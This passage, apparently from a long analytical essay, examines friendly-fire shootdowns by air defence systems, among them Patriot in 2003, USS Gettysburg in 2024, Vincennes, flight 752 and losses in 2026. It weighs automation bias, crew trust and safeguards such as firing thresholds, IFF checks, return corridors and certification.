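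Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Crews get awkward controls and displays. Developers miss dangers because they don't know how crews will use the system. And when operators find a fault, it is often too late to correct it. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "An insect could land on it even and change the settings", yet the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.

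A Patriot failure in 1991 fits this theory better than any explanation based on trust, because the crew had no wrong label to question. A timing error in the software grew as the computer ran, and the battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

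Discussing the 2003 shootdowns, Ding argues that contractors upgraded Patriot to meet technical requirements and left operators to cope with the remaining errors. Ding thinks better training would probably not have reduced the risk much, because operators had so little time and information with which to overrule the system.

It is uncertain how little time the operators in the Tornado case had. Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry said about a minute. Even an excellent crew could have done very little in ten seconds, but it might have seen the label change if it had a minute.

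The crews that held fire are the strongest evidence against blaming software alone. Alpha Battery, which spared the other F/A-18, and the crews that fired had systems from the same development process, so the process can't explain why only some crews fired. But crews also need evidence to check a label against, and greater scepticism would not have given the operators who shot down the Tornado any evidence that it was friendly.

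The waterfall method also doesn't explain why crews knew so little about misclassification. Redesigning the software would have been slow and expensive, but warning crews about errors that the tests had already revealed should have taken little time or money. The Army did not adequately warn its soldiers, and Hawley's account of a culture of trust explains that failure better.

Ding's case studies can't show how much the waterfall method increases risk. Three of the four are accidents, and none is a waterfall-built system that worked safely for years. The fourth is a success, in which engineers repaired the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul within 12 hours with help from its users. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. The two explanations also aren't independent, because Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who criticises the same acquisition process.

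The formula for dependent checks combines the two accounts. Software development largely determines how many wrong labels reach the crew and what evidence the crew can see, while trust affects what share of those labels the crew accepts. Halving either number halves the losses if the other stays the same, but it may not. If engineers cut the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.5% and the crew responds by accepting 90% of wrong labels instead of 50%, losses fall only from 50 to 45 per 10,000 friends.

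### When people distrust a correct system

A crew can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct label. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Ding's account makes it less clear that the operators in this example distrusted the system, because they may have misread a screen or looked up the wrong aircraft. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. Ding attributes this partly to a display that did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. The computer may also have moved the airliner's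 track number to a different aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. If the AI was right in about half of all rounds, people rejected its correct advice roughly nine times in ten. But the researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it, so the 45% may include many rounds in which participants had already given the right answer. They caution that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

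Better evidence comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, and then saw its answers. Their accuracy reached only 49.8%, although copying the AI should have brought it to about 76%. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%.

Distrusting all labels equally is a poor remedy for automation bias. An operator who rejects half of all missile labels at random would halve friendly losses but also let half of the real missiles through. The operator's check is useful only if the operator rejects wrong labels more often than right ones, so a trial should report both rates.

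Organisations can lose trust in a system as abruptly as crews can. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested.

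## Shootdowns in which the doubt came from people or was lost

In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews' screens showed a missile. When the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, its screens showed an "unknown" contact, and the crew decided it was a missile. A confident machine label also doesn't explain why the US cruiser Vincennes fired in 1988 or why an Iranian battery fired in 2020. Both shot down civilian airliners, so neither case was fratricide, but both show how crews come to misidentify an aircraft. Two losses in 2026, over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz, were friendly fire, but the public evidence doesn't yet show who or what misidentified the jets.

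### Failing equipment on the Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, but its crew had practised little with the rest of the group. It had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Nobody on the Gettysburg helped plan the Truman's air strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen on 21 December. Members of its watch team didn't understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

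The ship was also having trouble with two systems that identify friendly aircraft. Link 16, a radio network that automatically shares the positions and identities of ships and aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, such as displaying old replies or failing to display encrypted Mode 5 replies. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that IFF wasn't working.

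The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected. The carrier strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns.

As the jets returned, the crew had less reliable information about what was in the air. A new watch took over in the combat information centre, where the crew track contacts and control the weapons. The ship reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault. Air Force Times (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown", the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

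The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute, early on 22 December local time. The crew of the first jet, an F/A-18 set up to refuel other aircraft, saw the launch and thought the missile was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the missile destroyed their jet. The second missile followed another F/A-18, whose pilot tried to outrun it, and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Whatever prevented that shot might have prevented the others, but press accounts of the redacted investigation don't explain it.

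### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order

People outside the Gettysburg had evidence of the mistake almost immediately. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly units, on what the ship had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who monitored the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

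The Navy's division of authority may be part of the explanation. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, calls this "command by negation", meaning that a ship directing air defence may act unless the admiral or the admiral's staff object. For the staff, this is rather like Patriot's automatic mode, because the shot goes ahead if they do nothing.

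The two launches came so close together that even a prompt order might have been too late to stop the second missile. Investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. For the rest of the five minutes, the safety of any other friendly jet the ship targeted depended on the judgement of a crew that had just mistaken two jets for missiles.

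### The finding against the captain

The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention the captain's decision.

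Press reports quote a harsher finding. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), Task & Purpose, The Aviationist and The Washington Times (2025) all quote investigators calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", probably a transcription error. Investigators judged the decision wrong given all the information available to the captain, but they also found that earlier events, some outside the captain's control, had left the captain with a poor grasp of the situation.

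The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults it describes. TWZ quotes findings that list the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances that led to the shot. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in the ships' Aegis combat system.

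According to Breaking Defense, investigators also blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Although the screens showed "unknown", this criticism makes sense if the crew thought IFF was working and so took a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. The crew mistakenly trusted equipment that had failed without their knowledge, so automation bias may have played a part even though the machine did not classify the jets as missiles.

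### Could a hold-fire rule have used the evidence?

Weapons tight, an order to fire only at tracks identified as hostile, would have protected the F/A-18s for as long as they stayed "unknown". But Eyer writes that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is close to weapons free. Eyer also writes that after the helicopter landed and the radar picked up the first jet again, the ship misidentified it as a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming hostile missile. If so, the ship no longer treated the jet as "unknown" when it fired, and even weapons tight would have permitted the shot.

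Eyer describes three other pieces of evidence that the jet was friendly. One operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from it before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar coverage. Another had recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for the crew to notice.

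These details remain unconfirmed. Eyer's account relies on unnamed people and appeared by late February 2025, months before the Navy released its findings. It fits what the press has quoted from the investigation. The Washington Times reports that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly, and Task & Purpose quotes investigators as finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

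According to Eyer, Aegis already had one hold-fire rule. The system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. *Mark XIIA IFF*, from the Pentagon's weapons testing office (DOT&E), describes a query of this kind that can get a reply even from a transponder on standby. Such a query should help when a pilot has forgotten to switch the transponder back on, but it can't help if the ship's computer loses the reply.

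Eyer believes that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and reports of radar emissions were all getting stuck in the same part of Aegis. If so, trouble in one subsystem could block all three, and the lack of any friendly identification was much weaker evidence of an enemy than if the three sources had been independent.

A rule based on the condition of the equipment looks more promising than one based on the label. If IFF had a known fault, for example, the crew would have to ignore missing replies and find other evidence before firing at an unknown track. Several members of the crew had noticed the faults, but they didn't report them properly, and the new watch started without knowing. The ship could avoid this problem by automatically querying its own helicopter at regular intervals and warning the crew if no valid reply appeared.

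### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 descending to attack them and shot it down, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing steadily.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, also found that an operator had reported a military IFF code when the airliner was sending a civilian one. Investigators thought the operator had probably left the equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there.

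The ship fired even though some people had doubts. One crew member told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

A confidence threshold would probably not have helped, because Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and the crew were sure it was descending. A check on whether the crew's spoken reports agreed with the ship's data might have helped. If the crew reported that a target was descending while its recorded altitude was rising, the system could have required someone to resolve the contradiction before firing. In this case, the crew would have understood the situation better if they had relied more on the machine.

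### Flight 752 and a misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops a few hours earlier, and the unit was on alert for an American attack. The unit was operating a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system with its own radar.

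Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned the system with north, leaving an error of 107 degrees. This rotated the radar picture around the unit, so every aircraft appeared in the wrong place and seemed to be flying in the wrong direction, although range, altitude and speed were unaffected. Subtracting the error from the operator's readings gives the airliner's true position and course.

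| | On the operator's display | After correcting for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the unit | 250°, west-southwest | 143°, southeast |
| Course | 52°, northeast | 305°, northwest |

The corrected track fits an airliner leaving Tehran's international airport and heading northwest. On the display, it seemed to be approaching the capital from the southwest. The size of the displacement depends on the aircraft's distance $r$ from the radar:

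$$\text{displacement} = 2r\sin\left(\frac{107^\circ}{2}\right) \approx 1.6r$$

An airliner 10 kilometres away would therefore appear about 16 kilometres from its true position.

A confidence score based only on the track might not have revealed the error, because a rotated track is as smooth and consistent as a correct one. Comparing the system's tracks with outside information could have revealed it, because other airliners would also have appeared far from their known routes, and a civil flight plan would have shown a departure to the northwest at that moment.

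There was also a hold-fire rule that didn't depend on detecting the misalignment, and it would have saved the airliner if the operator had obeyed it. According to Iran's investigators, the operator needed permission from a coordination centre to fire. The operator's message about the target never reached the centre, so no permission came, but the operator fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

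This account comes from the state whose forces fired the missiles, which is a reason for caution. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but considered Iran's explanation incomplete and held Iranian authorities responsible.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A few days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command soon acknowledged that friendly fire was the cause, according to JED (2026), an electronic warfare journal. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists all three as friendly-fire losses. Neither the acknowledgement nor the list explains why the jets were misidentified.

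Press reports differ on who fired, and no public finding appears to have settled the question. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also cites sources who call it Kuwaiti friendly fire. Other reports blame a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot. The difference matters because if a ground battery fired, its software may have misclassified the jets, as Patriot's did in 2003, whereas a pilot's decision may have depended on what that person saw or expected to see.

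JED quotes a commentator named Fischer, who suspected that IFF was "perhaps not working correctly" and thought video of the incident showed that the F-15E crews' radar warning receivers had given no alert. Fischer was speculating within days of the incident. A missing alert would not show who fired, because a heat-seeking missile from a fighter would not trigger a radar warning receiver, and a receiver might also give no alert for a radar it recognised as friendly.

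### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

Less is known about the US F-16 that went down on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected near the coast of Oman, and an uncrewed boat picked the pilot up. Two days later, Central Command published a preliminary assessment that another US aircraft was responsible. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe the assessment as the military's first public explanation. An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16, but Slayton notes it is unclear whether they hit it directly.

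*US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) says that before Central Command's statement, The New York Times had reported that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16 and the alternative was an Iranian missile. The Iranian military had already blamed American misidentification. Central Command's assessment supports the friendly-fire theory but does not identify the type of aircraft that fired, the weapon it used or what its crew believed they were shooting at.

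Central Command called the cause "incorrect targeting". Toropin reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced the same day that the department would use this phrase instead of "friendly fire". The phrase can therefore describe a pilot's mistake as well as a computer's, and is not evidence that automation played any part. The full investigation was still under way as of 6 December.

### Certainty and contrary evidence in the five cases

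In the table, "abstention rule" includes rules that respond to missing permission or faulty equipment as well as to a low confidence score.

| Case | Who or what was certain | Contrary evidence | Could an abstention rule have acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew, who took "unknown" jets for missiles | The "unknown" label, known IFF faults and, by Eyer's account, a valid IFF reply | Yes, if it barred shots at unknown tracks or took account of the faults, and the crew had kept the label and reported the faults |
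| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, who believed an F-14 was descending towards them | Aegis data showing a climb, a civilian IFF code and a crew member's warning | Probably not a confidence threshold, but a check of the crew's reports against the data might have |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator, whose misaligned radar showed an aircraft approaching Tehran | The civil flight plan, and the true positions of other airliners | Not from the track alone, but an existing rule required the operator to hold fire without permission |
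| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established, with reports blaming either air defences or a single pilot | None made public | Unknown |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Not established, beyond the involvement of another US aircraft | None made public | Unknown |

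## The cost of holding fire, and safeguards that do not rely on the system's doubt

A stricter hold-fire rule might have saved the airliner over Tehran or the jet that the Gettysburg hit. But it would also stop some shots at real missiles, which can kill people. How much doubt should stop a shot depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The firing threshold

Suppose a track is either an attacking missile or a friendly jet, and the crew must fire now or not at all. Let $p$ be the chance that it is a missile, $L_F$ the loss from hitting a friend and $L_M$ the loss if a missile gets through. If interceptors always hit, firing has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_F$ and holding fire has an expected loss of $pL_M$. Firing is the better choice when

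$$pL_M > (1-p)L_F, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L_F}{L_F + L_M}.$$

If the jet carries two aircrew and the missile would kill 40 people on the ground, the threshold for firing is a 2/42, or 4.8%, chance that the object is a missile. A crew trying to lose as few lives as possible should therefore fire at a track that is 95% likely to be a friend. Chow's rule gave a threshold of 99% in an earlier example because, under that rule, a pause does little harm whatever the object is. Here a pause does no harm if the object is a jet but loses 40 lives if it is a missile.

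| People the missile would kill | Threshold for firing, with two aircrew at risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 40 | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% |

This is why rules of self-defence let crews fire under considerable doubt. The argument for doing so is weaker against an anti-radiation missile, which may threaten only the few people near the radar, than against a ballistic missile heading for a crowded camp.

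A crew that fired at 21 tracks, each with a 4.8% chance of being a missile, would on average destroy one missile and 20 friendly jets, killing 40 aircrew to save 40 people. Few commanders would accept that, partly because losing a jet does harm beyond the deaths of its crew. If a commander treats the loss of a jet as equivalent to 20 deaths, the threshold for firing rises from 4.8% to 33%.

The threshold also helps only if the estimate of $p$ is right. Suppose that in the 2003 war, a piece of evidence was 100 times more likely to come from a missile than from a friend. The chance of a missile was then about 2% if planners counted nine enemy missiles, and about 5% if they counted 23. The system would hold fire at 2% and fire at 5%. A classifier tested on equal numbers of missiles and jets would put the chance at 99% and fire in either case.

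Crews often have a third option, which is to wait and look again. The formula then applies only at the last moment when an interceptor could still work. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the RAF board thought the label would probably have changed if they had delayed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was labelled a missile, including the interceptor's flight time. Waiting may have added very little risk for the crew during much of that period.

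### USS Stark

The usual example of the danger of not firing is the attack on the US frigate Stark. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet, knew it was Iraqi and radioed it, but did not fire. They did not detect the missiles on radar, and a lookout saw them only shortly before they hit. The ship's Phalanx gun, which can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, was on standby. Iraq said the attack was a mistake.

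The rules of engagement allowed the Stark's captain to defend the ship, and the Navy later removed him from command. A year after the attack on the Stark, the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in the same region. Its crew may have been quicker to see a threat because they remembered that attack.

With one pilot in the jet and 37 sailors at risk, the firing threshold would have been 1/38, or 2.6%. But Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf without attacking American ships, so the chance that any one approach was an attack may have been lower. Shooting at every approaching jet could have killed more people than it saved, and might have started a war with Iraq. Readying the Phalanx would have been much less risky, because it could have fired at the missiles without anyone firing at the jet.

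The Stark is also a poor example of holding fire out of uncertainty. Its crew seem to have been fairly confident that an Iraqi jet was no threat to them, so their error was closer to confidently mistaking a threat for something harmless. The 37 deaths show how large $L_M$ can be, but not that an abstention rule would cause such losses.

### Patriot "out of the fight"

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was the broadest hold-fire order of the 2003 war, and Hawley writes that it took Patriot "out of the fight".

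Patriot's record suggests that the order was too broad. The Defense Science Board found that none of the nine ballistic missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. Patriot killed three aircrew in the two shootdowns, so it saved lives overall if the nine interceptions prevented more than three deaths. Nobody can know where each missile would have landed or whom it would have killed, but all nine threatened areas that Patriot was there to defend.

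According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, only the defence against ballistic missiles and a right to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles. A narrower order, withdrawing only that right to self-protection, would have saved the Tornado and left the ballistic missile defence intact, though it would not have saved the F/A-18, which the crews took for a ballistic missile.

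One strength of the Air Force's order was that its controllers could draw on flight plans and other radars, so their approval did not depend only on the battery's label. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The services may have found a way to give approval quickly enough, or they may have accepted the delay.

### Safe return corridors

Other safeguards aim to protect friendly aircraft while blocking fewer shots at missiles. One is a safe return corridor, a route that friendly aircraft follow home at an agreed height and speed. Batteries treat an aircraft's presence in the corridor as a reason not to fire. The Defense Science Board recommended corridors alongside repairs to IFF. Because this protection depends on where an aircraft is, it can work even when the software classifies a friendly jet as a missile with full confidence.

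The Tornado might have survived with a better corridor. It followed the published speed and height procedures for its return to Ali Al Salem, and according to The Cove air traffic control had cleared it to land. But the Ministry of Defence summary suggests that the procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were or which areas their missiles could reach. If they had, the aircraft might have taken a different route. A corridor also works only if the battery knows about it, and this battery was still waiting for its communications equipment.

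Corridors restrict where aircraft can fly. With about 60 Patriot batteries in the theatre, routes that avoided all of them could have been long or impossible, especially near the bases the batteries were defending. An enemy who learns the route can use it too. Planners can change it often, but then a pilot or a battery is more likely to have an outdated version. A damaged jet that is short of fuel may have to leave the corridor.

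A corridor would not have helped flight 752 if the operator had checked the airliner's position only on the radar display, because the 107-degree error would have made it appear outside the corridor.

### Narrower criteria and positive evidence of hostility

The RAF board wanted Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles narrowed to the types Iraq was known to have. This would probably have helped the Tornado, but the board published no measurements of how much.

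Suppose that broad criteria match 99% of real anti-radiation missiles and 1% of friendly flights, while narrow ones match 90% and 0.1%. If these missiles were as common as the nine ballistic missiles of 2003, switching to the narrow criteria would raise the chance that a matching track was a missile from about 2% to about 16%. But the narrow criteria would miss one real missile in ten. They also depend on good intelligence, because they fail if the enemy has bought a missile that nobody knew about. The Cove therefore recommends that Australia's army, air force and intelligence agencies keep revising the criteria for its new air defence system, NASAMS.

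A further safeguard is to require at least one sign that a friendly aircraft is unlikely to give, such as a launch that another sensor has detected. Under this rule, a missing IFF reply could lead a crew to check further but could never justify a shot. Weapons tight looks like such a rule, and according to The Cove, the battery that shot down the Tornado was under weapons tight. It gave no protection because the software's label was enough to make the track hostile, and that label was based on a flight profile and a missing reply.

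Requiring separate evidence would probably have saved the Tornado. It might also have saved the Gettysburg's jet, depending on what made the crew decide that an "unknown" contact was a missile. It is less clear that the rule would have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because the false track seemed to come with positive evidence, including a launch point in Iraq. The rule also delays firing, which matters most when the attacker produces few detectable signs. An anti-radiation missile usually homes in without transmitting, so there may be no signal to detect. The Stark's radar never showed the incoming missiles, so the crew could not have relied on it for an unmistakable sign of attack.

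### A second sensor

A second sensor helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. Another Patriot radar did little to protect the F/A-18, because interference could affect both radars. An airborne radar might have shown that no missile was there, or that the object was flying at a jet's speed. Of the safeguards discussed here, a second sensor of a different kind probably had the best chance of preventing that shootdown.

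The Cove reports that the other aircraft in the Tornado's pair had a working IFF system, and suggests that the battery crew would have been more likely to override the missile label if they had known the aircraft was one of a pair. A battery could treat an unidentified aircraft in formation with an identified friend as probably friendly. An enemy could exploit this rule by following a returning pair home, so it would work better as a reason to check than as a ban on firing.

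Connecting sensors is expensive and slow. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to evolve by about 2015 into a system called MEADS, with radars that looked in all directions and better links to other units, but the United States later decided not to buy MEADS. Connections also create a new way to fail, because software has to match tracks from different radars. If it matches them wrongly, it can label a jet as a missile.

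Having several sources does not guarantee that one will work. The Gettysburg's crew had trouble with IFF, Link 16 and radar coverage on the same night, though the problems may have had different causes.

A human observer can also make the same mistake as a machine. In April 1994 two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (EurAsian Times, *Hornet Downs Eagles*, 2026). The pilots received no valid friendly IFF identification, then looked at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones. Although eyesight and radio equipment have no faults in common, a pilot who has just received no friendly reply may expect to see an enemy, so the visual check may not be independent of the IFF check.

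The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait may be a similar case. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blames "Kuwaiti air defenses" and puts the losses at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait. If a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired, as later press reports claimed, there was daylight to see by, though fighters can also shoot from beyond visual range. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types carry IFF, and calls the failure to identify the F-15Es the most important gap in the story.

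### Making IFF more dependable

The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. This check would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault, since the lack of any confirmed reply during the mission suggests that the equipment failed early. Ground crew had tested only Mode 4, and only before the engines started.

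The check takes little time. At 30 seconds each, 41,000 sorties would need about 340 hours of controllers' time over the whole war. A fault can still develop after the check, so a second one before an aircraft comes within range of friendly batteries would be worthwhile. Crews also need to know what to do if a check fails. The RAF board found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

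A cockpit alarm for every kind of IFF failure would warn the crew of failures that happen between checks. With such an alarm and clear instructions, the Tornado's crew might have used the procedure for returning without IFF. An alarm takes engineering work and produces some false warnings, which can lead crews to ignore it.

None of this tests the equipment on the ship or at the battery. The Gettysburg needed an alarm on board, but one for lost power would not have sounded, because the equipment was switched on and producing output. TWZ quotes watchstanders' reports of old replies that stayed on the display, IFF data that did not match the data shared between ships, and tracks that spiralled. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's description of the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

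Mode 5 improves on the encrypted IFF that performed so badly in 2003, partly because it can get a reply from a transponder on standby. But it could not have helped the Tornado if the aircraft's power supply had failed. The Defense Science Board received a briefing on Mode 5's development in February 2004. Nearly 21 years later, the US cruiser Gettysburg had Mode 5 but shot at two US jets while its display was failing to show some Mode 5 replies. Every ally also has to buy compatible equipment and load the right keys, so a coalition gets the full benefit only when all its members have done both.

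### Aborting an interceptor in flight

An operator may still be able to stop a missile after launch, but needs new evidence of the mistake and enough time to act on it. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado probably had no new evidence, and the F/A-18's pilot had less than ten seconds.

The Gettysburg incident is the best case for this safeguard. Both jets' crews saw the missiles coming, and the first crew had time to discuss ejecting, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to stop.

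The people in the target aircraft know they are friendly, however the software classifies them. The Navy has a code word for a possible friendly-fire incident, "Bittersweet". A direct, well-practised radio channel between pilots and the firing ship would get their warning to the operator faster than a relay through the admiral's staff, and the equipment would cost little. But an enemy could imitate the call to stop a shot at a real missile, so the ship would need a way to authenticate it, which takes time the pilot may not have.

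### Tests with planted surprises

Flaws in any of these safeguards may not show until something unexpected happens. Hawley reports that in tests, Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003, mostly when events did not go as planned. A good trial would therefore include surprises, such as a friendly jet with a dead transponder, a battery without its codes, or a false missile track near a real aircraft. It would also include realistic attacks, because otherwise crews would learn that the safe answer is never to fire.

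To show with 95% confidence that crews in such trials shoot at fewer than one in ten planted friends, testers need 29 in a row without a wrong shot, and to show that the rate is below one in 100, they need 299. Simulators make that many tests practical, though Hawley warns that it is difficult to train people for extreme situations in them. The trials can't cover surprises that the testers didn't imagine.

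Finding errors is not enough if nobody acts on them. Tests had revealed Patriot's classification problem before the war, but the crews were never told. Hawley wants air defence units to be more like air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, which stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Such wariness is hard to maintain. The Truman, the carrier the Gettysburg was protecting, lost a jet in May 2025 when an arresting wire failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the loss to a faulty part, with poor maintenance and insufficient training among the contributing factors.

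### Certification before contract award

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that military AI systems should have to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Makers would have to show that a system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would record the results on a "model card", a standard document listing:

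- the training data and its known gaps
- the conditions in which the system has passed tests, and those in which it is likely to get worse
- known failures
- uses for which the system is not certified.

The last item could be the most useful against confident errors. A commander who reads that a classifier has never been tested on a particular ally's jets has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on its confidence score. If Patriot had come with such a card in 2003, and if its makers had filled it in honestly, crews might have learned that the software sometimes took aircraft for missiles. (The proposal concerns AI systems, so software like Patriot's might fall outside it.)

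The group's own example gives some support to the idea. Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, was trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It performed poorly when the Pentagon tried to use it to track refugees in Ukraine, and the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. A card listing the training data would have warned them. People did notice the problem, which is slightly at odds with the group's claim that such failures come without warning, but poor results are easier to notice over weeks of tracking refugees than in the minute before a missile launch.

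The proposal's timing is a difficulty because there may be only a prototype to certify before a contract is signed, and the maker will go on changing the software for years. A certificate for the first version is weak evidence about the tenth, so the Pentagon would have to repeat the tests after each major update. Testers also can't list every condition in which a system might fail, and an enemy who has tampered with the training data will try to keep the tests from revealing it.

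The need for this kind of check is growing. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon is looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. That would put trained classifiers into the setting where Patriot's fixed rules went wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages. It argues that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven. One of the two studies it cites was a laboratory experiment on drivers in automated cars, who could see the road, so an operator looking at a wrong symbol may need much longer.

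A five-second delay would probably have made no difference to the Tornado. The shortest estimate of the time the Patriot crew had to decide is less than ten seconds, which probably means more than five. The delay might have helped the F/A-18, since the launchers fired as soon as they were ready and the tactical director may not have meant them to. But the proposal exempts defensive systems that must fire without delay, and it lets commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles would very likely qualify for the exemption.

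### Speed and saturation attacks

That exemption makes sense because an operator may not have time to review every missile in a large raid. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and the operator spends five seconds on each, the operator will get through only 12. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley supports a high degree of automation against large raids and warns that operators who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed.

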